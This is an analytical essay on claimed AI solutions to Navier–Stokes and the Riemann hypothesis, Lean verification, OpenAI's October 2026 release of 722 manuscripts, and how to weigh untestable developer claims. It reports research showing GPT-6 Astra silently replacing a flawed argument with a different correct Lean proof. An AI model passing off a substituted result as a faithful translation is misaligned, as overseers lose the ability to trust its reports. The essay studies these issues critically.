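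These figures go well beyond what either company disclosed about the 2025 Olympiad. OpenAI's account also shows that staff guided the run in several ways:

- They gave the four official statements to separate groups of agents, A and B to some and C and D to others.
- They set easier problems as well. On one of these, nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that the Euler equations can develop a singularity with no outside force.
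- They decided after this success that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and showed them the Euler result.
- They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group had this guidance.
- They switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when it became available.

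As far as OpenAI's account shows, none of these steps supplied the central mathematical idea. But deciding which problem to work on, and which partial results to combine, is an important part of research. The result is evidence of what OpenAI's model can do when a team of researchers chooses its direction, and weaker evidence of what it would do on its own, given only the problem statement. We can also learn fairly little from it about the other Millennium problems, because OpenAI took agents off them early in the run.

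Outsiders can't repeat the run. They would need both versions of the model, the prompts and several million dollars' worth of computing. They would also have to keep the published proof away from the agents, as with the matrix multiplication bound.

### What the Lean check settled

The Lean code shows that the theorem is true, provided its formal statement matches the Clay problem. People still have to check that match, as Quanta Magazine points out. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, said he was thrilled by the solution.

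Many experts had hoped for a different theorem, however. According to Scientific American, the Clay problem as written is solved, but some may regard the outside force as a loophole. Statements A and C could both be true, because a fluid that breaks down under a precisely chosen outside force does not contradict A, which concerns a fluid with no outside force. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that on 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

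OpenAI also published a written proof, but the Lean check does not by itself show that this written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that an AI system can turn a wrong argument into a correct Lean proof. They gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. It factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the Lean proof confirmed the theorem but not the argument Astra was supposed to translate.

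Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes material. One lemma in the written proof bounds the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean version uses m + 5. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, by a different argument. They say the Lean code can't guarantee that the written proof is right, but they don't say the proof is wrong.

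The first mismatch looks harmless. The written argument splits the function into waves, each with a frequency k from a two-dimensional grid, and needs the sum of 1/(1 + |k|)³ over the grid to be finite. In two dimensions any power above 2 is enough, so the step appears sound and the Lean version just requires a stronger condition than necessary. The mismatches still matter for claims about the internal model's ability, because that model found the proof and Astra translated it. If Astra could depart from the original, it could also have filled gaps in it. Someone has to read the written proof to find out whether it was complete before Astra translated it.

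### Buckmaster's questions about the training data

Buckmaster and Alpöge published related results about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, and the timing matters for the dispute that followed. They had worked on these problems for almost a year in a personal collaboration, with a great deal of help from Claude and Codex.

| Date (2026) | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Breakthrough on the Euler equations with a smooth force | |
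| 22 August | Lean check of that proof | |
| 28 August | | Training of the new model under way |
| 1 September | | Rumour arrives; the effort begins |
| 5 September | | Agents find the Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | | Lean check complete; OpenAI contacts the pair |
| 7 September | Euler result published, shortly before midnight | |
| 8 September | | Navier–Stokes result published |

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI product. In a statement that Willison quotes, Buckmaster wrote that he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on their Codex sessions or had access to them. He wrote that OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, and that he got no answer when he asked again about training. He did not claim to know that OpenAI had used their work.

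OpenAI responded in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before publication, and that no specific user data had been accessed to solve the problem. It wrote that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped to improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. It also said that the two sets of proofs differ significantly.

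The dates do not rule it out either, since the breakthrough came almost two weeks before 28 August. The mathematics is more reassuring, because OpenAI's agents proved that the Euler equations can develop a singularity with no outside force, while Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof needs one. For Navier–Stokes, the pair had only an unverified proof of a somewhat easier version. A model that had simply memorised their drafts would not have produced either of OpenAI's theorems.

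A hint from the drafts is harder to rule out. For anyone working on Navier–Stokes, the most valuable thing in them may have been the knowledge that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach could be made to work with a smooth force. A model could benefit from that without remembering much. But both teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's earlier work, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. If both teams started from the same papers, a shared approach would be expected.

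OpenAI says the rumour prompted the effort. The rumour wrongly claimed that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a Millennium problem, but it suggested that current models could solve such problems. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour of a bug can now be enough for somebody's agents to find it.

OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by searching its training data for distinctive passages from the drafts, which Buckmaster and Alpöge could supply. If the search found nothing, direct copying would become very unlikely. Data without names, or data that OpenAI had summarised or rewritten before training, would be harder to trace. The cleanest test would be to train a second model without any of the pair's data and repeat the run, but this would be extremely expensive, and outsiders would still have to trust OpenAI's account of it. OpenAI offered to show the two mathematicians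 all its prompts. These would help show what staff told the agents, but not what the model had learned in training.

The two sides also disagree about the private talks over credit. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied trying to strip Alpöge of credit for his own work and apologised for one remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

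The answers to Buckmaster's questions affect what one should expect of the model on its next problem, though not whether the theorem is true. If nothing from the drafts reached the model, it solved a Millennium problem in less than four days, starting from the published literature and guided by its researchers. If something did, the run may show only that the model can finish an approach that two experts had already mostly worked out. A researcher choosing a tool for unpublished work has a more practical reason to want to know whether the drafts reached the model.

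### Anthropic's two results on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood trivial ones, lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane. If it is true, the number of primes up to a given size is always close to its expected value.

Anthropic announced a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of the zeta function's non-trivial zeros lie on the critical line, and "an unreleased research version of Claude" raised that lower bound to 67.2 percent. The model had been trying to settle the full hypothesis, which was no closer to a solution than before, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*.

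Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Its first 650 ideas failed. He told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 more copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's arguments. Sumner's later messages were mostly encouragement. The successful approach combined recent work by several number theorists with a paper from 2000. Claude built a quadratic form in which zeros on the line contribute positive directions and zeros off it contribute negative ones, then bounded its rank using averages that specialists already knew how to calculate.

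Two Anthropic mathematicians studied the proof, and Claude helped a third employee produce a Lean version. Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper at short notice. Anthropic also published detailed transcripts of Claude's work, which give outsiders some evidence about the conditions it worked under. Readers can look for where the main idea appears and see whether a person suggested it. But they must trust Anthropic that the transcripts are complete, and they can't learn from them what the model had seen in training. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens, about 1/4,000 of what OpenAI used for Navier–Stokes, so an outsider with access to the model could have afforded to repeat them.

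On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no written proof. Eight days earlier Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works on formal proofs, had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Checkers soon answered all four.

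| Buzzard's question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? | Yes. The definition was already in Mathlib, Lean's public library, and people read it by hand. |
| Does the code compile? | Yes, all 175,187 files. |
| Does it prove the theorem as stated? | Yes. Two comparison tools found the statements identical, and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. |
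| Does it exploit a bug in the kernel, the small program that checks each step? | No sign of it. Several independently written kernels also accepted the proof. |

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof within a day. Rubinstein published the scripts for his own checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so anyone can repeat them. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a rewritten version of the proof, about 76,000 lines long, and six kernels accepted it after five hours of checking. For comparison, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, on the same day as Alpöge's announcement. About eight hours later, Vakil noted that several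 people had used AI models to find problems in it.

Mathematicians accepted the November proof before they understood it. In *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that a proof that passes the computer check will very probably satisfy him too, but that he still has to do the work. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but doesn't prove any of them outright.

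Rubinstein and Golden both call the system that found this proof Claude, without naming a version. The name Claude covers the models Anthropic sells as well as research versions like the one from August, and Alpöge, as an employee, may have had access to both. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a customer could have used the same model.

Claims in the four-page note that lie outside the Lean code are harder to check. The note gave an enormous length for a written version that Alpöge had chosen not to publish. Reporters repeated the figure, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, said that it surprised him more than the proof did. Three days later Alpöge said it was a joke, according to Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026). The joke didn't affect the proof, but no one could have detected it by checking the code.

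The code also doesn't show how Alpöge and Claude shared the work. In passages reprinted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge writes that he had the two of them combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided them to the right general setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. He credits Claude with a decisive suggestion about how many times to repeat one of the main constructions. By his account, the proof took almost six weeks of collaboration between Claude and an expert number theorist, from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. That is a very different test of a model from the one in August, when Sumner offered words of encouragement. Transcripts like those from August would let other mathematicians judge how much of the proof depended on Alpöge.

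## What mathematicians asked the companies to disclose, and what OpenAI disclosed

A company that publishes a proof from an unreleased model also decides what else readers learn about the work. Anthropic's August transcripts gave readers an unusual amount of information. In September 2026, nine mathematicians listed what they thought every company should publish, so readers could check a company's disclosures against a list it had not written. A week later, OpenAI released hundreds of results after consulting the nine mathematicians.

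### The advisory group

On 21 September OpenAI announced that the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the pace had surprised the company's own mathematicians and led to internal discussions about how to inform the field. OpenAI did not give details of the results at the time.

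On the same day, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) introduced itself. Its members are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood, and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts it. According to AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI had approached some of the members about an external advisory board. They agreed with OpenAI to form an independent group instead, and invited the others. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, traces OpenAI's approach to *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a critical statement that nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed.

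The members of AGMAI are unpaid, promise to publish their advice, and have no power over any company's decisions. Wood said in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) that the group would advise any AI company that wanted its advice. Hairer says that only the nine members take part in their conversations, and that they have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, "besides the obvious confidentiality requirements". The members may therefore know things about OpenAI's work that they cannot disclose.

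The group also has an indirect link to Google. The Institute for Advanced Study is a partner in Google's AI for Math Initiative, which comes with Google.org funding. So are Imperial College London and the Simons Institute, where Hairer and Srivastava work. The group doesn't seem to have softened its advice because of this link, since its first request would restrict Google as much as OpenAI.

Some mathematicians doubted that advising the companies was worthwhile. Jerome Buzzi replied to Hairer's post that the companies could easily have hired academics if they had cared about academic standards. Hairer accepted that companies might ignore the advice or use it for publicity. He joined anyway, partly because he thought mathematicians who refused to say how to do better could hardly complain afterwards.

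### What 600 replies can show

AGMAI surveyed mathematicians through an online form. It had received more than 600 replies by 29 September, eight days after the launch, when it published its recommendations in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The survey was specifically about OpenAI's announcement that many results existed, which gave no details. AGMAI writes that "a clear plurality of respondents" supported the recommendations, which it addresses to any company whose models are likely to have a significant impact on mathematics.

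These 600 mathematicians chose to reply, and people with strong feelings are more likely to do so, so the error could be much larger than the four percentage points or so expected from a random sample of that size. If a quarter of mathematicians were critical of the companies and were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up half of the replies. A plurality can also be well under half. And someone who was annoyed by OpenAI's announcement might want different rules for a company that proves a single theorem and publishes the proof immediately.

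We therefore can't tell from the survey what share of mathematicians would support each recommendation. But several hundred people cared enough to write within days, and their replies probably drew the group's attention to problems that nine people would have missed. Hairer himself says the nine are not a representative sample of the field. The case for the recommendations rests mainly on the reasons behind them.

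### What the group asked for

In its recommendations, AGMAI first asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. It says it does not endorse the practice and offers the rest of its advice because companies are doing it anyway. AGMAI says a company that produces significant results should release them responsibly and as soon as possible.

If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the group wants the usual preprint, journal submission and talks. If nobody understands the paper yet, the group wants the company to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the chain of thought (the model's intermediate working), the time taken and the estimated cost of the computation for each result. The group also wants the company to document how it came to use AI on that problem. A company that releases many results at once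 should also document how it chose the problems and how many others "of comparable difficulty" its models tried and failed to solve.

Other recommendations concern the papers. The company should look for earlier work containing the same ideas and cite it, even if the model found them independently. It should have a model rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary mathematical paper, formalise as many proofs as possible, and state clearly which ones it has not formalised. It should deposit everything in a repository that no AI company controls. It should also fund work to understand the results, but let existing non-profit institutions decide who gets the money.

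The prompts and summaries are evidence of the conditions under which a result was produced. Giving a model only the problem is a very different test from also suggesting a technique or telling it to look for a counterexample. Readers need the time and cost to judge whether they could afford to do the same. The count of failures is evidence of general ability. It is the most unusual request, because mathematicians don't normally publish a list of the problems they failed to solve. They don't need to, since their colleagues can ask them or give them another problem. But when only the developer can run a model, outsiders have to rely on the developer's record.

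None of this information would let an outsider use the model. The group objects to models that "remain inaccessible to the broader scientific community", so a company could largely address this objection by giving mathematicians access. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the group's warning that research on internal models "risks creating a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field".

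### The release of 6 October

OpenAI published its results a week later in its own repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Constantin reports that OpenAI gave the model that had solved Navier–Stokes about 4,000 problems, and that the model produced all 722 of the published manuscripts, which cover 372 families of results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives the same three figures. Anyone can count the manuscripts, but the figure of 4,000 problems comes only from OpenAI.

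OpenAI reported in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result used about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly convert this to 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes run used 6,500 times as many tokens as the top of that range. According to a Scientific American passage reprinted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI also said that almost all the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

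Two results did not follow the standard procedure. One is a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, by far the strongest result of its kind at the time. A person edited that write-up to make it more readable. The other is a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem.

Some of the 372 families are only partial solutions. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 percent of the problems and special cases of another 27 percent. The result is a counterexample in 78 families. In most of the others, it is a proof or disproof of a general statement, which usually takes a longer argument.

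On 10 October, four days after the release, 42 percent of the results had complete Lean proofs. OpenAI promised to add more as it obtained them. It had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, and it keeps every earlier version public so readers can see the changes. OpenAI had warned that some results without a formal version might have problems. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research mathematics.

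As with Navier–Stokes, someone also has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this for the whole collection. It is easy for some results, such as the one about the zeta function, whose formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition in Lean's public library. An outsider has already repeated the computer check for that result.

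Other results depend on one another. The 62-page solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which asks whether one algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other papers from the same release. Nobody had confirmed either paper by 10 October. A serious mistake in either could invalidate the 62-page proof, even if that proof has no errors of its own.

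### Requests and disclosures side by side

The table compares the group's requests with what OpenAI had published by 10 October.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | OpenAI intends to continue |
| Name of the model | "An internal frontier model" |
| Prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results |
| Summarised reasoning for each result | Summaries for the same ten |
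| Time and estimated cost | Computing estimates in ChatGPT Pro usage; about three hours on average |
| How the company chose the problems | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | About 4,000 problems attempted in total |
| Formal proofs where possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42 percent; more to follow |
| Repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository; alternatives under discussion |
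| Citations and readable exposition | Improvements promised for future releases |
| Funding for human understanding | Workshops, conferences and special programmes promised |

OpenAI credits some of these disclosures to the group's advice. The total number of attempts is especially welcome, since companies rarely volunteer their failures.

OpenAI fell furthest short on prompts. It published them for ten of the 372 families and chose which ten. If almost every result came from a single prompt, the other 362 prompts should take little effort to publish. They would show whether staff gave the model only the problem or also hinted at the answer. Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling the ten summaries "reasoning traces", because the summaries compress the model's attempts. But AGMAI had asked only for summaries, so the main problem is again that OpenAI published so few.

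It would also help to know how many times OpenAI sent each prompt, because a result from a single prompt to a single agent could still be the best of 20 responses. The three-hour figure is also ambiguous, because it may cover only the successful agent. In that case, a customer who wanted the same result might have to pay for all 20 attempts.

OpenAI did not name the model, but this matters less than it may seem because OpenAI says which earlier result came from the same model. It updated the model partway through the Navier–Stokes run, so the 722 manuscripts may also come from several versions. If OpenAI gave the checkpoint number for each manuscript, readers could see whether later versions solved more problems.

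### How many problems the model did not solve

The model's success rate cannbe found by dividing the 372 families of results by the 4,000 problems, which gives about 9 percent, because a family does not necessarily correspond to one problem. A family may answer several of the problems OpenAI posed, or contain several papers about one of them. Some papers may also prove supporting results that were not on the list.

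The success rate depends heavily on what is counted. If each family corresponds to one problem and only full solutions count, the model solved about 234 of 4,000 problems, or 6 percent. If each manuscript addresses a different problem, the model made at least some progress on 722, or 18 percent. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the list of problems and marking a result or a failure beside each.

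A list would also show how hard the problems were. Leech and colleagues compare the 9 percent with a rate of 45 percent from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but the same model, or even a better one, could have a lower rate on harder problems. They also report that the release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems ranked the most important in mathematics. This gives a second estimate of the success rate that doesn't depend on OpenAI's count. If the ranking predates the release, the model solved at least 18 percent of that list, and a larger share of those it tried if OpenAI did not give it all 500. However, the ranking is by importance rather than difficulty, and AI systems may rank problems oddly.

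Readers can't calculate a model's success rate without knowing how many problems it attempted. Suppose two developers each publish 372 correct solutions to open problems, but one developer's model attempted 400 problems and the other's attempted 4,000. The published proofs could look alike, but a mathematician with a similar problem would have a 93 percent chance of getting a solution from the first model and about a 9 percent chance from the second.

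Counting failed attempts also raises the estimated cost of a solution. If they took as long as the successful ones, OpenAI's evaluation used the equivalent of about 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro, or 32 hours for each family of results. At the prices Leech and colleagues estimate, each family would cost between about $1,100 and $11,000, instead of $100 to $1,000.

The number of failures also affects how far readers should trust the proofs that have no Lean version. Suppose the model writes a wrong but convincing proof for one in a hundred of the problems it can't solve. With about 3,600 unsolved problems, it would produce 36 such proofs. If none were caught, they would make up about a sixth of the roughly 216 families without complete Lean proofs. A model that solved 372 problems out of 400 would have only 28 chances to make the same mistake. Three withdrawals in four days is far fewer than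 36, but few people can read a long research paper in that time. Constantin reports that one mathematician who had worked on Navier–Stokes doubted that all the results had been properly checked.

Outsiders cannot verify the figure of 4,000 either, because they didn't see the list of problems before the model started. A company could make its results look better by leaving out problems on which its model made no progress. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, and it would be odd to invent a count that makes the success rate look as low as 9 percent. For its next evaluation, OpenAI could remove the doubt by giving AGMAI the list in advance. The group could keep it confidential and later confirm that the published count was complete.

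### Should companies test open problems on unreleased models?

OpenAI did not agree to stop. It said in its announcement that it would keep evaluating internal models on mathematics and other sciences because it wanted to give scientists its best tools and was working to release the model responsibly. It also said it wanted the results to advance human knowledge.

A developer needs hard tests to know what a model can do before selling it, but that doesn't show the tests must use open problems. Questions with unpublished answers, like First Proof's, test research ability without taking a problem away from anyone. OpenAI could reply that its models are becoming too strong for tests with known answers, as GPT-6 Astra nearly is for FrontierMath. But Astra did not solve all of First Proof's October batch, so new research problems could still reveal a better model. The main difficulty is supply,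 since First Proof produces ten problems at a time, while OpenAI found about 4,000 open ones to try.

AGMAI's main objection is to unequal access. A doctoral student may spend years on a problem that an internal model the student can't use can solve in an afternoon. Prompt publication at least lets the student stop, but it doesn't make up for the lost years or the lost chance to compete. This is a strong argument for opening access sooner. It is weaker if the model is too dangerous to release, though even then a company could let selected mathematicians use it for their own problems.

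The group also holds that whoever writes a paper should understand the argument, check it and take responsibility for it. Nobody could do that for 722 manuscripts in a few weeks, and Scientific American expected mathematicians to need months to understand them. OpenAI's promised workshops may help, although AGMAI wanted outside institutions to distribute the money and OpenAI did not say in its announcement who will. The objection about understanding applies equally to public models, since a customer can use one to write a proof that nobody understands. It therefore supports rules about publication more than a ban on testing unreleased systems.

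Before the October release, Hairer criticized the companies for publishing high-profile results on privately controlled websites with "abject levels of scholarship" and minimal effort at presentation. AGMAI also urged companies not to treat mathematical results as marketing for their models. OpenAI can fix much of this without changing what it tests. It has promised better citations and exposition, which suggests that it accepts part of the criticism.

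The Association for Human Mathematics objects to the work itself. It condemned the October release and wrote, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, disagrees in *The Mathocalypse*. He imagines the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had asked *him* to prove all those strange identities, and notes that the association speaks only for its own members. He still wants mathematicians to press the companies to behave better, and to keep human understanding at the centre of the subject.

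If the companies stopped such testing, outsiders would lose some of their best evidence about unreleased models. The October release contains hundreds of proofs that mathematicians can read, along with a rough count of failures, and it appeared before the public could use the model. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because a company could keep testing in private without announcing the results, whereas anyone can see whether a company has published its prompts.

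## How much an untestable claim should change an estimate

OpenAI says it gave its model about 4,000 problems before the October 2026 release, but outsiders cannot check the number. Most announcements about unreleased models include similar claims, for example that the model had no tools or that nobody helped it. Readers can treat these claims as testimony and weigh each one by how likely the developer would be to make it if it were untrue.

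### Bayes' rule applied to an announcement

Bayes' rule turns this idea into a calculation with three inputs. The prior, p, is the probability that a reader gave the claim before hearing the announcement. The other two are the chance a that the company would make the announcement if the claim were true, and the chance f that it would make it if the claim were false. The probability after the announcement is

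a × p / (a × p + f × (1 − p)).

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Imagine 1,000 situations like that of July 2025, in which a company's model may or may not have solved five Olympiad problems under exam conditions. With a prior of 30 percent, the model solved them in 300 of these situations. If companies announce 95 percent of real successes, they make 285 true announcements. If they also announce a success in 5 percent of the other 700 situations (the false-claim rate, f), they make 35 false ones. The probability that an announcement is true is then 285/320, or about 89 percent. If f is 30 percent instead, there are 210 false announcements, and the probability falls to 285/495, or about 58 percent.

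The effect of the announcement depends on the ratio of a to f, which is 19 in the first case and about 3 in the second. If a company would be just as likely to make the announcement whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1 and the announcement should not change a reader's estimate.

A claim may be false because staff made an honest mistake, such as marking a flawed proof too generously or giving the model a hint they thought unimportant. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* says that including the number 6 anywhere in the instructions for problem 4 would be cheating. Neither company published its full instructions from July 2025. The more such mistakes a reader counts as making the claim false, the higher f should be.

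Forecasts from before the contest are a reasonable source for the prior. A commenter in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed to a prediction market that had put the chance of an AI gold at roughly 40 percent just before the announcement. That prior rises to 93 percent with the lower false-claim rate and 68 percent with the higher one. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, published before the contest, gave a 5 percent chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or 6 or find a qualitatively creative solution. A 5 percent prior rises to only 50 percent with the lower rate and 14 percent with the higher one. But problem 3 was unusually easy, and over 15 percent of the students solved it. Anyone using this forecast should have raised it on seeing the exam, before any company had announced a result.

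Recreations with public models also raise the prior. Huang and Yang showed that a language model could write the five proofs, though not how OpenAI had run its model. If that moves a reader's prior from 30 to 80 percent, OpenAI's announcement raises the estimate to 93 percent, even with a false-claim rate of 30 percent.

### From a correct answer to general ability

Readers who accept that a proof is correct and the company described the conditions honestly must still estimate how the model would do on the next problem. A weaker model that had many chances could also have produced the proof.

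Suppose, again only for illustration, that a strong model solves 60 percent of some kind of problem on the first attempt and a weak one solves 10 percent. A reader thinks the company has a 30 percent chance of having the strong model. If the company picks one problem at random, tries it once and succeeds, the reader's estimate rises to 72 percent. Now suppose the company makes 20 independent attempts and can recognise a correct proof. The strong model is almost certain to succeed, but the weak one also succeeds 88 percent of the time, so the estimate rises only to 33 percent. The arithmetic is the same if the company tries 20 different problems once each and announces one that it solved.

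Knowing the number of failures can reverse the conclusion. If the company reports that its model solved two of 20 problems with one attempt at each, that result is about 60,000 times as likely to come from the weak model as from the strong one. A reader who saw only the two proofs might have taken them as evidence for the strong model.

This was the difficulty with the ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026 from an internal version of Astra. OpenAI said each problem cost under $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that it had not reported how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. OpenAI published Lean proofs and an AI-written reconstruction of how the model found each argument, which Willison considered fairly transparent, though he also wanted the prompts.

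A set of problems can also favour a model by luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that five of the 2025 exam's problems were rated 25 or less on Chen's difficulty scale, which had happened only once before since 2000. Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US Olympiad in May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. A model with no new mathematical ability could therefore have earned the same 35 points. Epoch AI thought the more interesting achievement was reliability, because each company submitted only one proof per problem and none of the proofs for those five problems had a logical gap. This is good evidence about the system as a whole, provided the system and not a person chose which proof to submit.

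OpenAI's claim of generality was harder to assess. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reprints a post in which Gary Marcus pointed out that the model had scored only slightly better than Google's specialised system of 2024, and that people were assuming, without direct evidence, that it was far more general. OpenAI said that its new techniques helped with tasks whose results are hard to verify. One commenter in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* objected that a computer can check a proof once someone has translated it into a formal language, so training might have exploited a feature that most hard-to-verify tasks lack. Another replied that long written proofs are still much harder to check than the numerical answers that OpenAI's earlier models had handled best. Both points seem right, so success with written proofs was evidence that the techniques worked beyond numerical answers, but weak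 evidence about tasks on which experts disagree.

### What makes a false claim more or less likely

An impressive result helps a company attract customers, investors and staff, and it helps more if no rival has announced the same thing first. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) treated the timing of the July announcements as a sign of this competition. Pressure to announce first can lead to false claims even when no one is dishonest, because people in a hurry check less.

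For example, OpenAI entered an unreleased model in the first round of First Proof in February 2026. The rules excluded mathematical help from people. OpenAI ran the model on all ten problems and posted its attempts on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had a high chance of being correct, but Scientific American reported that mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of them. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI lowered the number to five and acknowledged that its proof for problem 2 was wrong.

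OpenAI also said that staff sometimes suggested the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented. For some problems, staff chose the best of a few attempts. The model was still in training, and it solved two problems at first and at least three more as training went on, so the proofs came from several versions. OpenAI conceded that the process was "not as clean as we would like in a properly controlled evaluation". These admissions are easy to believe because they make the result less impressive. A company's statement that nobody helped its model is harder to believe, because the company would want to say so whether or not it was true.

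#### The cost of being caught

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* that OpenAI had little reason to lie about the Olympiad, because someone might expose the lie and OpenAI would later have to produce a model that could do what it had claimed. This is a good argument where exposure is likely. If a company would lose 20 times as much from exposure as it would gain from a successful lie, lying is worthwhile only when the chance of exposure is below about 5 percent. The chance would be far higher for a false statement about a published proof, but it might not be for one about how many attempts the model made, since only a few employees may know.

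Meta's experience with Llama 4 shows how serious the consequences of misreporting results can be. Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, admitted that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation, according to VnExpress' *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*. LeCun was criticising Meta's management on his way out, so his account of the motives may be one-sided. But if he is right about the consequences, the risk of facing them did not stop the team from fudging the results.

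An expected release should discourage exaggeration for the same reason. The effect is strongest when the company releases the model it made the claim about, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeekMath-V2. If the company releases a faster or cheaper version, as Google did with Deep Think, it can attribute a lower score to the changes, and outsiders cannot tell whether the original claim was exaggerated. A company could make its promise of a release more useful by stating in advance what score the released version should reach.

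Readers gain some further evidence as time passes. Suppose hidden human help has a 40 percent chance of being exposed within a year. Of the 210 false announcements in the earlier example, 84 would be exposed and 126 would remain. A reader who had heard of no exposure after a year could raise the estimate from 58 to 69 percent.

#### Grading and rules fixed in advance

Outside grading lowers the rate of false claims about whether an answer is correct. According to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*, Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected in July 2025 that nobody had marked OpenAI's proofs by the Olympiad's official guidelines. Mowshowitz replied that the proofs were public and somebody would probably have spotted a serious mistake. His argument is convincing about the correctness of the proofs, but neither official markers nor public readers could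 check the conditions under which the model produced them.

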